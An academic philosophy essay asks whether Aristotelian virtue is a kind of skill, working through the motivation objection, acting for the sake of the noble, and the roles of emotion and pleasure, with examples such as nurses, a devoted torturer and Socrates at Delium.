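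Other philosophers claim that skill comes with at least four motivational constraints, which they think together defeat the motivation objection: an aspiration for excellence, a commitment to the game, a concern with beauty and truth, and a concern with the goods of persons. The first two resemble Annas's drive to aspire and Watson's commitment to the game, and Dougherty's objections seem to apply to them as well. Concern for the goods of persons is more promising, because it is what the surgeon lacks. A single skill that required it would refute the second premise of the objection, and nursing is the obvious candidate. But a colleague who knew both nurses well would still rank Joan equal to Hilda in nursing skill, and would say that Joan lacks something else. If the four constraints are standards by which we judge skilled people, a person can have the skill and fall short of them.

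One could use "expertise" to mean ability and right motive together. Birondo recognises that this has a drawback. Skill accounts are appealing partly because psychologists know a good deal about how people acquire skills, which might show how people acquire virtues. But if psychologists have been studying only the "anemic" kind of skill, we can learn less about virtue from their results than Stichter hopes.

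### The devoted torturer

Even if one of these accounts is right that a full expert must be wholehearted and care about the work for its own sake, Stichter's example of torture raises a problem. People can be good or bad at torture, and someone could become an expert at it and respond faithfully to its distinctive demands. He might practise hard, never botch a session through laziness, and refuse a better-paid job, but greater devotion would make us think worse of him.

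Stichter infers that even committed expertise falls short of virtue because it lacks practical wisdom. The end of a skill, he says, is essentially fixed, as winning is in chess. An expert must know how to achieve that end but need not judge whether it is worth achieving. Virtue requires that judgment. If the torturer acquired practical wisdom, he would realise that he ought not to torture at all. Stichter also describes a tennis player who stops to help at a car accident on her way to a match, knowing that she will miss the match. She has judged wisely what tennis is worth compared with saving lives, but nobody would say that this makes her a better tennis player.

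It is also not enough for people to be committed to morality as they understand it. Stichter points out that someone might try to be the best Nazi they can be.

The other two accounts have the same gap. Birondo says that drug cartel hitmen could have genuine expertise, and that their apparent courage is only an imitation. Dougherty, who includes "thief" among his roles, answers a similar objection by saying that a good role occupant needs only the ends of the role, just as a good cobbler needs only the ends of cobblery. This is enough for an analogy with the virtuous person, which is all he wants, but it also means that a torturer could occupy his role admirably.

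Practical wisdom is partly like skill. Stichter uses the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's example of a child who falls into a fast river. A merely well-meaning person jumps straight in and cannot keep up with the current, whereas a practically wise one first runs along the bank to get ahead of the child. Both want equally to save the child, but they differ in know-how. The ability to tell what other people need is also a kind of know-how. A generous person needs to be good at it, but so does a psychopath who preys on the vulnerable, and Stichter does not count the psychopath as partly virtuous for having it. He thinks skill leaves out the judgment of ends.

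Birondo objects that this contrast is too sharp. The end of medicine is always health, but doctors still have to work out what pursuing health amounts to in a particular case, for instance when a patient who is suffering incurably makes a free and competent request to come off life support. On Aristotle's view, human life also has a fixed but general end, *eudaimonia* or flourishing, and a virtuous person has to work out what it amounts to, just as a doctor does with health.

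That is a fair criticism of the phrase "essentially fixed", but it doesn't solve the problem of the torturer, who can also deliberate about what good torture requires in a particular case without asking whether to torture. Birondo says that an expert's practical intelligence requires reflection on the ends of a practice only from within it. This leaves Stichter's contrast as one between interpreting an end and asking whether to pursue it at all.

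Birondo grants that some gap between virtue and skill remains, because a person can choose whether to be a doctor but not, short of drastic measures, whether to be human. The tennis player can leave the court and no longer be subject to the demands of tennis, but being off duty does not excuse her from deciding whether to help the people in the car.

### What is left of the claim

Hacker-Wright also resists the skill model. As Dougherty reports, he holds that motive matters to virtue but not to skill, and that virtue requires practical wisdom while skill does not. Stichter concedes the point about wisdom but still maintains that virtues are skills, relying on an argument from Zagzebski, who herself distinguishes virtues from skills. James Wallace had argued that virtues cannot be skills because every virtue is valuable and not every skill is. Zagzebski replied that this shows only that some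 skills are not virtues, and every virtue might still be a skill. Stichter therefore holds that virtues are the skills that deal with morality, and that they require practical wisdom for that reason.

Virtues could be skills that also require the right motives, just as squares are rectangles that also have equal sides. But if the right motives come from something other than skill, then skill alone doesn't explain virtue. Stichter holds that practical wisdom guides the virtuous person's skill. He denies that practical wisdom is itself a skill, because its core is a broad knowledge of what is good and bad for people. So by his own account, the element that separates a kind person from a talented torturer is not a skill.

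There is a further gap between this wisdom and the right motive. Stichter says that a torturer with practical wisdom would realise that he ought to stop, but people can realise this and carry on, especially if they are well paid. Birondo follows Aristotle in assuming that practical wisdom always comes with the motives and other inner states of virtue. If Stichter assumes this too, his account does include the right motives, but they come with the wisdom and not with the skill. If he doesn't, it may not include them at all. Either way, the second premise of the motivation objection still holds for skills in general, and the objector has to give up only the inference that virtue cannot be a special kind of skill.

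The replies do achieve something short of that. Stichter's argument from practice shows that skill and virtue both take sustained effort, but not what the effort is for. His argument about performers shows that Watson's contrast is less stark than it looks, since we do hold working doctors and serious athletes to a standard of commitment. Dougherty best explains why the surgeon falls short as a doctor, but only by giving up the claim that virtue is a skill. Birondo is convincing about half-hearted and deliberately bad performances on which lives depend, but much less convincing about money.

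The claim that virtue is a skill can still be informative after all these qualifications. It implies that meaning well is not enough, and that kind people must be able to do things that others cannot, such as noticing when somebody is only putting on a brave face. Stichter adds that giving weapons to psychopaths would not be generous, even if they want weapons most of all. His account also excludes any supposed virtue that lacks the complexity of a skill.

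The claim is probably truer of some virtues than of others. Robert Roberts, whom Stichter discusses, treats patience as a "skill virtue" and argues that someone who deliberately fails to be patient may act wrongly without lacking patience. Stichter disagrees because he sees choosing not to be patient when morality requires it as a failure of patience. Roberts seems at least partly right, since a torturer might need a great deal of patience but would not need compassion.

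Adding a motive may also make the skill model less useful to some of the people who wanted it. Nick Schuster explains in the summary of a talk, *Moral Psychology Lab Meeting*, that virtue ethicists turned to skill for a clear account of how virtuous people reason. But virtue ethics is committed to judging actions by the people who do them, whereas with ordinary skills we judge the actions first. We call someone a good archer because her arrows hit the target. If we have to know why she shoots before we can call her a good archer, archery no longer makes virtue easier to understand.

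## What does it mean to act for the sake of the noble?

Whether or not virtue is a skill, virtuous people have some motive that Joan and the money-minded surgeon lack. Aristotle usually describes it as acting for the sake of *to kalon*, which English translators render as "the noble" or "the fine". The Greek word also means "beautiful". Irwin (2004) observes in *O bom e o certo* that Aristotle seems to use it for both moral and aesthetic qualities without distinguishing between them. Ross often translates it as "honour", so his brave man acts "for honour's sake", but Aristotle doesn't mean that the brave man wants recognition.

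In III.7 Aristotle says that a brave man faces frightening things as he ought, for the sake of the noble, which he calls the end of virtue. He considers a man who seeks death to escape poverty or unhappy love a coward, because such a man only wants to get away from something painful. In IV.1 he says that generous people also give for the sake of the noble, which includes giving to the right people, in the right amounts and at the right time. Someone who gives for another reason, as Gilderoy did to see his name on the list of donors, should be called something other than generous.

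The chapter on self-love, IX.8, is harder to like. Aristotle says that good people will give up money, honours and even their lives for their friends, but that they still get the greater good, since the friend gets the money and they get the nobility.

Aristotle devotes a whole book to justice but, as Terence Irwin notes in *Beauty and morality in Aristotle* (2011), he never discusses the noble explicitly. Readers have to work out what he meant by it from passages like these.

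### Virtue for the sake of its rewards

In *Eudemian Ethics* VIII.3, Aristotle describes people who act well but not for the sake of the noble. Health, wealth, honour and power are good by nature, he says, but they harm people who are foolish or unjust. A good person is someone who benefits from them. The Spartans are good in this sense. They think they should have virtue, but only because it brings these natural goods, so when they do something noble, its nobility is not their reason for doing it.

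Above them Aristotle places people who have *kalokagathia*, or nobility-and-goodness, and who value virtues and virtuous acts for themselves. Justice and just acts are noble because they are praiseworthy in their own right, unlike health, which is worth having but which nobody deserves praise for.

Wolt (2022), in *Phronêsis and Kalokagathia in Eudemian Ethics VIII.3*, cites the historian Félix Bourriot, who argues that in Sparta "noble and good" was a title for men who had distinguished themselves in battle, whatever their birth or wealth. The Athenians borrowed the expression from Sparta. If Bourriot is right, Aristotle denied the Spartans a title that they had used first.

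It is unclear whether these Spartans have the virtues. (Aristotle's word for them is also uncertain. The manuscripts have "wild", and "good" first appears in a fifteenth-century printed edition, although Wolt says nobody doubts that he treats them as good.) The answer affects the first premise of the motivation objection, that nobody has a virtue without the right motive. According to Wolt, Sarah Broadie holds that people can have the virtues of character and still lack nobility-and-goodness. If the Spartans are such people, Aristotle allows here for a kind of virtue without the right ultimate motive, and the premise is true only of complete virtue.

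Wolt argues instead that anyone who has the virtues of character also has nobility-and-goodness, though he still counts it as a distinct virtue. This would mean that the Spartans lack the virtues, even if they fight steadily. His view fits better with II.4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where a just person must choose just acts for their own sake. That work has no chapter on nobility-and-goodness, and Wolt thinks this is because Aristotle relies on practical wisdom there to unify the virtues.

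### What makes an act noble?

Someone can choose an act both for its own sake and for the sake of the noble, although the two seem to clash. Nobility belongs to the noble act itself, whereas health is a result of swimming that a swimmer might get in other ways. So someone who swims for her health doesn't choose swimming for its own sake. But if a man repays a loan that the lender has forgotten, because it would be shabby not to, he is choosing to repay it for what repaying it is.

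Roochnik (2015), in *Courage and Shame*, quotes Irwin as holding that calling an act noble just means that it is worth choosing for its own sake. Roochnik agrees that the two descriptions are inseparable but denies that they are identical. If they were, "for the sake of the noble" would not explain what makes an act worth choosing.

Rogers (1993), in *Aristotle's Conception of To Kalon*, explains the noble (to kalon) in terms of order and fittingness. Aristotle often connects the word with order, symmetry and definiteness, and early in the *Eudemian Ethics* he gives health and temperance as examples of things that are kalon because of their order. Virtue also has a balance, since a virtuous person feels and acts at the right times, towards the right people, for the right end and in the right way. In Aristotle's chapter on magnificence, the virtue of spending well on a large scale, a vulgar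 rich man spends in ways that don't fit the occasion, giving a club dinner as lavish as a wedding and dressing a comic chorus in purple.

Fittingness seems necessary for a noble act, but order cannot be enough, because health is orderly and Aristotle excludes it from the noble in VIII.3. Roger Crisp proposes in *Nobility in the Nicomachean Ethics* (2014) that the noble is what is morally praiseworthy. This fits VIII.3 better, though it leaves open what the praise is for.

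In *Aristotle on Moral Virtue and the Fine* (2006), Lear adds that order always serves an end. A thing has the order that makes it beautiful when its parts work together for its good. Lear relies partly on III.3, where Aristotle says that people who could reach an end by several means look for the best one. She takes him to mean that a practically wise person will choose the finest of several equally effective means. Someone could cover a proud friend's rent by handing over the cash with a lecture or by quietly paying the landlord. Either way the friend keeps the flat, but the quiet payment is finer.

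Lear also thinks that fine acts make their goodness easy to see, and that they strike us as fine when they seem to show what kind of person the agent is. Richard Kraut, in *An Aesthetic Reading of Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that "beautiful" is the best translation of the Greek word *kalon* in some of the most important passages, which would make beauty one of the virtuous person's reasons for acting.

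A torturer's session might also be well organised for its purpose, so Lear has to require that the end be good. Irwin says more definitely which ends count. At the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls it finer to achieve the human good for a whole city than for one person, and Irwin infers that noble acts are those that serve the common good. Roochnik grants that a passage in the *Rhetoric*, which calls acts noble when people do not do them for their own benefit, supports Irwin. But temperance is hard to fit into this account. A man who stops after one helping for the sake of his health does something noble by Aristotle's standards, and it is a stretch to say that he does it for the city.

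Roochnik's own objection concerns the citizen-soldier, who stands his ground out of shame and a wish for honour. Aristotle says that this state is the most like true courage and that such a soldier desires something noble. Roochnik argues that if the noble were the good of others, a youth spent worrying about how one looks to one's comrades would be poor training for virtue. He suggests that the brave man keeps the young soldier's wish to look noble but comes to care how he looks to himself. On this view, the brave man stays at his post because running away would be an ugly betrayal of who he is.

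This explains how a boy who fears disgrace might grow into a brave man, but it seems too broad as an account of virtue. The devoted torturer could also say that this is who he is, and so could the nurse who answers call bells because nursing is what she does. Roochnik also requires the virtuous person to be free of inner conflict, but a contented torturer might meet that condition.

Korsgaard (2008), in *From Duty and for the Sake of the Noble*, distinguishes an act from an action. Handing a neighbour a hundred pounds is an act, while handing it over so that she can bury her husband is an action, because it includes the person's purpose. Korsgaard argues that Aristotle and Kant agreed that people choose actions in this sense, and that moral value belongs to actions. On this view, a person who acts "from duty", in Kant's terms, or "for the sake of the noble", in Aristotle's, is moved by the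 worth of the whole action.

Aristotle and Kant still disagree about the pleasure that Aristotle demands of virtuous people, since Kant finds a special moral worth in those who do their duty against their inclinations. Korsgaard traces this disagreement to how they understood pleasure, which Aristotle thought of as a way of perceiving that something is good and Kant as mere feeling. Cornelius grumbles as he writes his cheque, so on Aristotle's view he is missing something about the gift, whereas on Kant's view he may see its value perfectly well.

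Like Whiting's suggestion about the rescuer, Korsgaard's reading makes the end part of what a person chooses for its own sake. It also fits III.7, where the brave man faces the right things from the right motive. It explains what is wrong with the Spartans, since holding the line for land and reputation is a different action from holding it to protect the city. Her distinction does not settle which ends make an action noble, but Irwin's common good is at least part of the answer.

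### Socrates and Laches

Price (2012), in *Aristotle on virtue*, uses a story from Plato's *Symposium* to show how an ordinary goal and the noble can guide the same act. The Athenian army has scattered, and Socrates is retreating with his companion Laches. He walks as calmly as he would at home and watches friends and enemies alike. He makes it obvious even from a distance that he will fight back if attacked, and both men get away.

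Socrates' outer goal is to save his own life and Laches'. This explains most of the details of his behavior. He looks around to see where the enemy is, and he looks formidable to keep attackers off. If he had wanted to kill an enemy soldier, he would have behaved differently. A man who took the same risks merely to show how calm he was would have been a swashbuckler.

The outer goal isn't enough to make the retreat brave, because a clever coward could also work out that looking fierce is the safest way to leave a battlefield. Price thinks Socrates may also have an inner goal of acting bravely and so achieving the noble. Socrates pursues this goal without doing anything extra. He risks his life to save Laches, and he does all of that for the sake of acting well.

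The difference would show if the only way Socrates could see to get Laches away had been to push a wounded man into the path of the enemy. Someone with only the outer goal would have had no reason to hesitate, except perhaps that others might be watching. Socrates would have had to look for another way or give up, because rescuing Laches that way would not have been acting well.

It doesn't follow that Socrates cares less about Laches than about his own good conduct. Price says that Socrates aims to save Laches for the sake of acting well, so he can't act well here without that aim. It also doesn't make sense to ask whether he acts well for Laches' sake. If a generous motive for acting well made the conduct better, one could ask for a generous motive for that better conduct, and so on without end.

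Price admits that Aristotle leaves the special value of the noble unclear. On Aristotle's view the best of life lies in what people do, so Socrates had a better day than the man he saved, though Laches might have found that hard to believe.

### Caring about one's own nobility

A less attractive explanation of Socrates' calm is that he cared mainly about being a man who stays calm. Bernard Williams examines motives of this kind in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, where he defends people who refuse to do something repugnant even when refusing leads to a worse outcome. Their critics accuse them of being possessive about their own virtue. Williams's essay isn't about Aristotle, but his discussion of that accusation bears directly on IX.8.

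Williams thinks that a morally self-indulgent person has replaced concern for the people who need help with concern for his own generosity. He compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. A generous man probably starts from a thought like "I want to help", and does not usually reason from "I am a generous man".

But thinking about virtue is not always self-indulgent. Someone who asks what a generous man would do, and then does it, is thinking about generosity but not about his own. So Albus, who writes his cheque because he wants to do the generous thing, is not being self-indulgent. Williams adds that we are less inclined to suspect people of self-indulgence when they sacrifice a lot.

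Aristotle's good man does give up a great deal in IX.8, but Aristotle also counts what he gains. He says that a good man may leave a fine deed to his friend, because it can be nobler to be the cause of the friend's doing it, and that here too the good man gives himself the larger share of the noble. A friend who learned that he had stood aside for this reason might reasonably feel used.

Crisp replies on Aristotle's behalf that what justifies a way of life can differ from what moves people within it, and that Aristotle is an egoist about justification but not about motivation. The good man knows that caring for his friends is part of the best life for him, but he still cares for them for their own sake. Similarly, most fathers know that looking after their children makes their own lives better, but few do it for that reason.

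Price adds that people need not consciously ask themselves how to act well every time they act. Socrates, for example, could have spent the whole retreat thinking about the road and Laches.

Suppose the woman who means to dive after the drowning child finds that somebody else has already pulled him out. If she wanted the child to be safe, she will be relieved, but if she wanted a noble deed of her own, she will be a little disappointed. On Price's and Korsgaard's readings, the noble gives her no reason to be disappointed, because the child's need made the rescue worth choosing. I think these replies are good enough for III.7 and IV.1, where Aristotle says nothing about who gets the larger share. They work less well for IX.8, where nobility is a prize that the good man wins. Roochnik's reading is the most vulnerable to Williams's criticism, because he thinks the wish to see oneself as noble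 prompts the virtuous person to act.

A harder case is Socrates' refusal to help arrest Leon of Salamis. The oligarchs who briefly ruled Athens ordered him and four other men to bring Leon in for execution. The other four fetched Leon, while Socrates went home, at the risk of his own life. His refusal did nothing for Leon, so he may seem to have cared only about avoiding wrongdoing himself.

Price defends him on the ground that we are responsible for our own acts in a way that we are not for other people's. Caring about this is different from caring about one's own pleasure or advantage. Williams would say that the thought "not through me" doesn't settle the matter, because it isn't a motive in itself. A man might think it because he fears being polluted, is too proud to let others push him around, or cannot bear to see an innocent man killed, and he would have gone home in each case.

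### Fine work

A joiner who sands the back of a drawer, though nobody will see it and the customer would pay the same if it were rough, also seems to act for the sake of the fine. Aristotle gives some support to the idea that she has the virtuous person's motive in a narrower field. In II.6 he says that good craftsmen look to the mean, and that people say of good work that nothing could be added or taken away. In IV.2 he calls the magnificent man "like an artist", because he can see what is fitting and asks how to make the result most beautiful, not how to get it cheaply. Irwin notes that Aristotle also calls a tragedy kalon (fine) when its construction makes it fit for its purpose.

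If the noble is order, or fitness to an end, the joiner's motive is hard to distinguish from the virtuous person's. But this doesn't help an account of virtue as a skill much, because the motive, like Annas's drive to aspire, would be a feature of some skilled people rather than of the skill itself.

It is also doubtful that the joiner and the virtuous person have the same motive. The joiner cares about the drawer, while on Price's account someone who acts for the sake of the noble tries to respond to everything that matters in the situation, including whether to be making a drawer at that moment. If the joiner goes on sanding while her neighbour's house burns, she acts badly even if the drawer is excellent. Her love of fine work would also give her no reason to refuse to build a beautiful rack for a torturer. A concern for the noble that covered only furniture would lack most of what makes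 it a virtuous motive.

Williams mentions another difference between skills and virtues. Skills suffer when attention goes to the wrong thing, as when a pianist starts thinking about her fingers. Virtues can also suffer when concern goes to the wrong thing, and in this, he says, they resemble the affections. A joiner who sands a drawer partly to admire herself as a craftswoman may still make a perfect drawer, provided she keeps her attention on the wood. A man who visits a friend in hospital to admire himself as a friend may say and do everything right, but the friend would be unhappy to learn why he came.

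## Is feeling the right emotion part of a skill?

The man in the hospital bed might also be unhappy with a visitor who comes for his sake and says the right things but feels nothing. The three conditions in II.4 do not clearly rule this visitor out, since they concern knowledge, choice and firm character. But in the next chapter, II.5, Aristotle argues that a virtue is a state of character. He rejects the view that it is a passion such as anger, pity or joy, because nobody earns praise simply for feeling afraid. He also rejects the view that it is a bare capacity to have passions, because people have that by nature. He explains states of character as ways of standing well or badly towards the passions. Someone who gets angry too violently or too feebly, for example, stands badly towards anger.

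In II.6, standing well means feeling emotions such as fear and pity neither too much nor too little. Aristotle's list of what has to be right includes the motive as well as the time, the object and the person. The right amount varies from person to person, just as a beginner needs less food than the wrestler Milo. A few feelings, such as spite and envy, have no right amount. Aristotle takes the idea of a right amount from good craftsmen, so although he separates virtue from craft, his account allows that feeling rightly may be a kind of expertise.

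Whether feeling the right emotion is part of a skill depends on what the emotion is for. An emotion can help people notice what matters, and it can move them to do something about it. Other people may also be owed the emotion, even when it does neither. To separate these, imagine another nurse on the ward, Ruth, though there may never have been anyone quite like her. Ruth is as well trained as Hilda. She believes that her patients' lives matter, so she is not there for the wages as Joan is, but she has no emotions about her patients.

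### Noticing what matters

Hilda sometimes knows that a patient is in trouble before she can say how she knows. Virtue ethicists often describe moral knowledge this way, as seeing what a situation calls for, and many think people learn to see it by learning to feel properly. Fridland (2017), in *Motor Skill and Moral Virtue*, quotes John McDowell, who holds that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what kindness requires, and that the virtue is this sensitivity.

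The comparison with skill helps virtue ethicists explain talk of "seeing" what to do, which can otherwise sound evasive. McDowell himself complained that philosophers who believe in a special faculty of moral intuition have nothing helpful to say about how it works or why anyone should trust it. A radiologist's ability to spot a shadow on an X-ray, by contrast, is not mysterious. Fridland relies on studies of athletes showing that practice changes what experts look at as well as what they do. Skilled tennis players, for example, use early cues to judge where a ball will go. She argues that doing the right thing in the right circumstances likewise trains people to pick out what matters morally.

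Noticing when a consideration applies is a different ability from knowing which considerations matter. Lawrence Blum, whom Fridland discusses, describes a man on an underground train who sees a woman standing with heavy shopping bags, but it doesn't strike him that she is uncomfortable. He may still know that people should give up their seats to those who need them.

Skill also helps to explain why good people often respond without deliberating. Long practice seems to store situations in memory together with the responses that suit them, so a chess master can see a good move without considering all the bad ones. If the practice was varied and attentive, the response will adapt to an unfamiliar position, as a habit would not. But experts make mistakes, and their perception is limited to their own field, so skill at reading X-rays doesn't help in chess. Anyone who trusts moral perception because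 it resembles expert perception has to accept that it will be fallible and patchy too. This is a difficulty for philosophers who describe a perfectly virtuous person as always seeing what to do.

A radiologist can spot a tumour without pitying the patient, so none of this shows that noticing requires emotion. Loev (2022) argues that intuitions are emotional experiences, including the intuition that there is exactly one line between any two points. If that is right, a person with no emotions at all would have no intuitions. But Ruth lacks only emotions about her patients, so she could still have a hunch that a drip is running too fast.

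Fridland also cites Jesse Prinz, who says that psychopaths call their crimes "wrong" without understanding the word's import. Yet Stichter's predatory psychopath notices other people's needs very well. Ruth's handicap is probably smaller and more practical. Hilda's concern draws her attention to a man who hasn't rung his bell, whereas Ruth has to remember to check on him. She could make up for most of the difference by stopping at every bed.

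Emotions can also mislead people. Stichter, in *Learning from Failure*, describes two studies in which Cameron, Payne and Doris showed participants disgusting pictures and then asked them to judge an unrelated wrongdoing. Participants who tended to lump their unpleasant emotions together judged it more harshly, even though the researchers had warned them about the effect, but those who were good at telling such emotions apart did not. In the second study, the researchers briefly instructed some participants to attend to the differences between their emotions, and disgust did not influence those participants' judgments. These were laboratory judgments of wrongdoing that participants had only read about, but they suggest that people can learn to correct for a misleading emotion.

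A skill account can therefore accommodate this role of emotion. An emotion that helps someone notice things is useful to the extent that it is accurate, and practice can make it more accurate. If Ruth notices the same things in another way, she lacks nothing that this role requires.

### Being moved to act

Stichter uses the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how emotion keeps people to their standards. People feel satisfied when they meet a standard they have adopted and bad when they fall short, and the prospect of feeling bad discourages them from falling short. The effect is stronger the more they value the standard. This applies to playing the cello as well as to being honest, since a cellist who winces at the thought of a botched entry will practise it again.

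The emotion can also be too strong. Stichter cites a study by Paciello and colleagues of how people react to others in need. The more distressed the participants themselves felt, the more they resorted to what Bandura calls moral disengagement, redescribing a situation so that one's conduct no longer seems to violate one's standards. People who mainly felt empathy for the person in need did this less.

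Something similar happens after a failure. A nurse who has given the wrong dose may dread what her colleagues will think. She may feel that she is a wholly bad person, and then she will probably become defensive, because she sees nothing she could repair. Or she may be ashamed of a specific failing, such as carelessness, that she can work on. Gausel and Leach, the psychologists whose distinctions Stichter adopts, reserve the word "shame" for this last feeling. Stichter suggests that people who can tell such feelings apart will find it easier to improve, though he says this needs more evidence. The idea fits II.6 well, since the nurse has to feel bad about the right thing and to the right degree.

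The Stoics would have told Ruth that she was better off without fear. Paytas (2021) reports in *Be not afraid* that Seneca compared a frightened person to a madman and that Epictetus grouped fear with envy, greed and spite. But Aristotle thought it right and even noble to fear some things. In II.3 he also criticises people for defining the virtues as states of impassivity without adding "as one ought".

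The Stoics have a reasonable case that people can act well without emotion. A firefighter who judges that the roof is about to fall can leave the building without being afraid, and Ruth can answer a bell because she judges that someone needs her. Kant would not have thought less of her for acting without sympathy, since he held that acting from sympathy had no true moral worth. Perhaps conviction without emotion would not get real people out of a chair at four in the morning. But that would only show that human beings need emotion to keep going, and a skill account can allow for this just as it allows for the cellist's wince.

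Bandura's mechanism doesn't explain why it matters whom the emotion is about. If Hilda's only reason for going to the man who rang was to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, her guilt might get her to his bedside every time, but she would be no more compassionate than Joan. To be compassionate, she has to be worried about him. Practice can teach people to feel more or less strongly and to recognise what they are feeling, but whether Hilda worries about the patient or about her own conscience depends on what she cares about. As the example of the surgeon who operates for money showed, a person can be highly skilled without caring about the right things. So a skill account can explain how emotion moves people reliably, but something else has to explain the concern behind the emotion.

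### What other people have a claim on

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Michael Stocker (1976) describes a hospital patient recovering from a long illness, who is bored and restless when Smith arrives, having once again crossed town to see him. The patient thanks him so warmly that Smith protests that he is only doing his duty. The patient takes this for modesty, but as they talk he realises that Smith means it literally. Stocker thinks that people ought to be moved by what they value. He objects that someone motivated by what modern ethical theories call valuable would miss much of what is good in life.

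Smith has the wrong motive, so his visit doesn't show that anyone has a claim on his feelings. Suppose instead that Ruth visits an old friend because he is lonely and she wants him to have company, without any thought of duty, and he discovers that she feels no affection for him. He would have less to complain of than the patient Smith visited, but he would probably still be hurt. If she explained that she had been numb since her mother's death, he would excuse her. The fact that she needs an excuse suggests that he could otherwise have expected her to feel affection.

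The clearest cases of emotion having value beyond its usefulness are those in which there is nothing left to do. A patient on the ward dies although everyone treated him correctly. Ruth and Hilda both fill in the forms, then Ruth takes her break and Hilda cries in the car park. If emotions were good only for noticing things and getting people to act, Hilda's grief would be pointless, but few people would think it is. Aristotle discusses an emotion of this kind in II.7. Righteous indignation is pain at other people's undeserved good fortune, while an envious person feels pain at anybody's good fortune. Aristotle can rank indignation above envy even if neither person does anything.

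A defender of skill accounts may reply that such feelings are useful later. Stichter values shame after a moral failure because it prompts people to make amends and improve, and Hilda's grief may make her more careful with the next patient. But this reply doesn't work for Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, because the driver has no mistake to correct. His friends will tell him that he couldn't have helped it, and they are right, but they would be uneasy if he agreed too readily.

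Another reply is that grief matters only as evidence of how much someone cared. But grief also seems to be part of caring. Caring about someone includes minding when things go badly for them, and people who care don't stop minding when it stops being useful. Epictetus advises in his *Handbook* that one may groan along with a mourner, as long as one doesn't groan inwardly. A mourner who found his friend following this advice would feel much as Smith's patient did.

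### Feeling on demand

A skill account might also cover grief by treating the right feeling as the result that the skill brings about. On this view, Hilda's tears are a success and Ruth's lack of tears is a failure, like an arrow that misses the target.

Some people have to produce feelings for a living. In *The Managed Heart*, the sociologist Hochschild (1983) studied flight attendants at Delta Airlines, where she heard a pilot tell trainees to go out and "really smile". She called this work emotional labour, in which workers bring on or suppress feelings to keep up an outward appearance that puts other people in the right state of mind. Inspectors for a guide that ranked airlines sometimes tested Delta's attendants by being deliberately demanding, and reported that the attendants never lost their composure.

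Hochschild distinguishes two ways of doing the work. In surface acting, people change only their face, voice and posture. In deep acting, they bring on the feeling itself and let the expression follow. Her main example comes from the Russian director Constantin Stanislavski, whose friends once blindfolded him at a party and pretended to operate on him. When it occurred to him that they might really cut him open, he began to tremble. Stanislavski told actors never to aim at an emotion directly, but to use their own memories to imagine the circumstances that would give rise to it. Deep acting therefore has techniques that people can learn and adapt to different situations, which makes it a skill by any ordinary standard.

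Suppose Joan learns it. Her hospital may not have asked for warmth before. In a later preface, Hochschild describes how Beth Israel Hospital in Boston reorganised its nursing after a merger, and acts such as listening to a patient's story or patting an arm lost importance and were missing from the charts. Joan's hospital now asks patients how well cared for they felt, and pays a bonus for good answers. Joan is thorough, so she doesn't settle for a fixed smile. On her way to a bed she imagines that the man in it is her father, and by the time she arrives she is really worried about him.

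Joan now feels the right emotion at the right time, towards the right person and to about the right degree. Of the items on Aristotle's list, she lacks only the right motive. Her worry is real, but she brought it on to get the bonus. She would like it to end with her shift, though it may not. One flight attendant told Hochschild that after a long trip she was exhausted but couldn't stop giggling, chattering and ringing her friends. If the man dies after filling in his questionnaire, Joan has no reason to imagine anything that would make her feel for him.

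A feeling that people have to work at can still be the right one. A student told Hochschild about learning that a close friend had suffered a mental breakdown. His roommate seemed more shaken than he was, and he thought he should be more upset. He put his reaction down partly to distance, since the friend was in a hospital hundreds of miles away, so he began to picture him there. This is much the same technique as Joan's, but the student used it because he thought his friend deserved more from him, and it would be harsh to call his sorrow fake. Hochschild says that people follow "feeling rules" about what they owe one another in a given situation, and she compares the efforts they make in private life to an exchange of gifts.

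The student still falls a little short of Aristotle's ideal, as Cornelius did when he grumbled over his cheque. Aristotle says in II.5 that we feel anger and fear without choosing to. Good people don't decide to be sad when they hear bad news about a friend, though they may have done much over the years to become the kind of people who would feel sad.

Research since Hochschild's book supports a distinction between feelings that people work up and feelings they simply have. *Beyond surface acting*, a study of hotel staff by Diefendorff and colleagues, found that surface acting, deep acting and the expression of genuine feeling are distinct. *Persona-mediated dissociation* cites a meta-analysis that linked surface acting to depression, anxiety and insomnia but found no consistent link between deep acting and poor mental health. So Joan's technique may be better for her than a fixed smile,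 though it may not do much for the hospital. *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment*, a review of the research, reports that both kinds of acting are only weakly related to job performance. The man in the bed has reason to care whether his nurses feel anything, but if the review is right, a hospital that cares only about performance has little reason to.

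Emotion regulation can therefore help people feel what they owe to others, but someone with the skill may still not give others what they are owed, because a person can use it to earn a bonus as well as for a friend's sake. A skill account therefore cannot fully explain right feeling. Hochschild quotes Nietzsche's remark that a man who always wears the mask of friendliness will eventually become friendly, and this could happen to Joan. After some years of imagining that her patients are her father, she might worry about them without trying, including the ones who have already filled in the questionnaire. The skill would then have helped to make her compassionate, much as practice does on Aristotle's account, but she would no longer need it in order to worry about the man in the bed.

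## Does the virtuous person's pleasure differ from the expert's enjoyment?

Suppose this has happened, and Joan now goes to her patients because they need her. At four in the morning a bell rings. She gets up at once, worried about the man who rang it, but she would far rather have stayed in her chair and has to push herself down the corridor. She has the right motive and the right emotion, but Aristotle would still rank her below Hilda if Hilda goes without having to push herself.

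Aristotle ties virtue to pleasure most strongly in I.8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he says that nobody would call a man just who did not enjoy acting justly, or generous who did not enjoy giving, and that the same holds for every other virtue. In II.3 he makes the weaker claim that the pleasure or pain people take in what they do is a sign of their character. If two men refuse a second helping, the one who is happy to go without is temperate, and the one who resents it is not. But a sign can be missing, just as someone can have flu without a fever, so the claim in II.3 allows for an honest person who takes no pleasure in honesty, which I.8 rules out.

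Neither passage means that virtuous people do good in order to enjoy it. Aristotle says that lovers of horses enjoy horses and lovers of justice enjoy just acts, because they already love them. In X.3 he adds that we would want the virtues even if they brought us no pleasure.

### Pleasure in an activity

For Aristotle, enjoying an activity is more than having a pleasant sensation while doing it. Some of his contemporaries thought that pleasure was the process of making up a lack, as when a hungry man eats. Aristotle objects in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.12 that people enjoy thinking without first lacking anything, and he defines pleasure as the "unimpeded" activity of a natural state.

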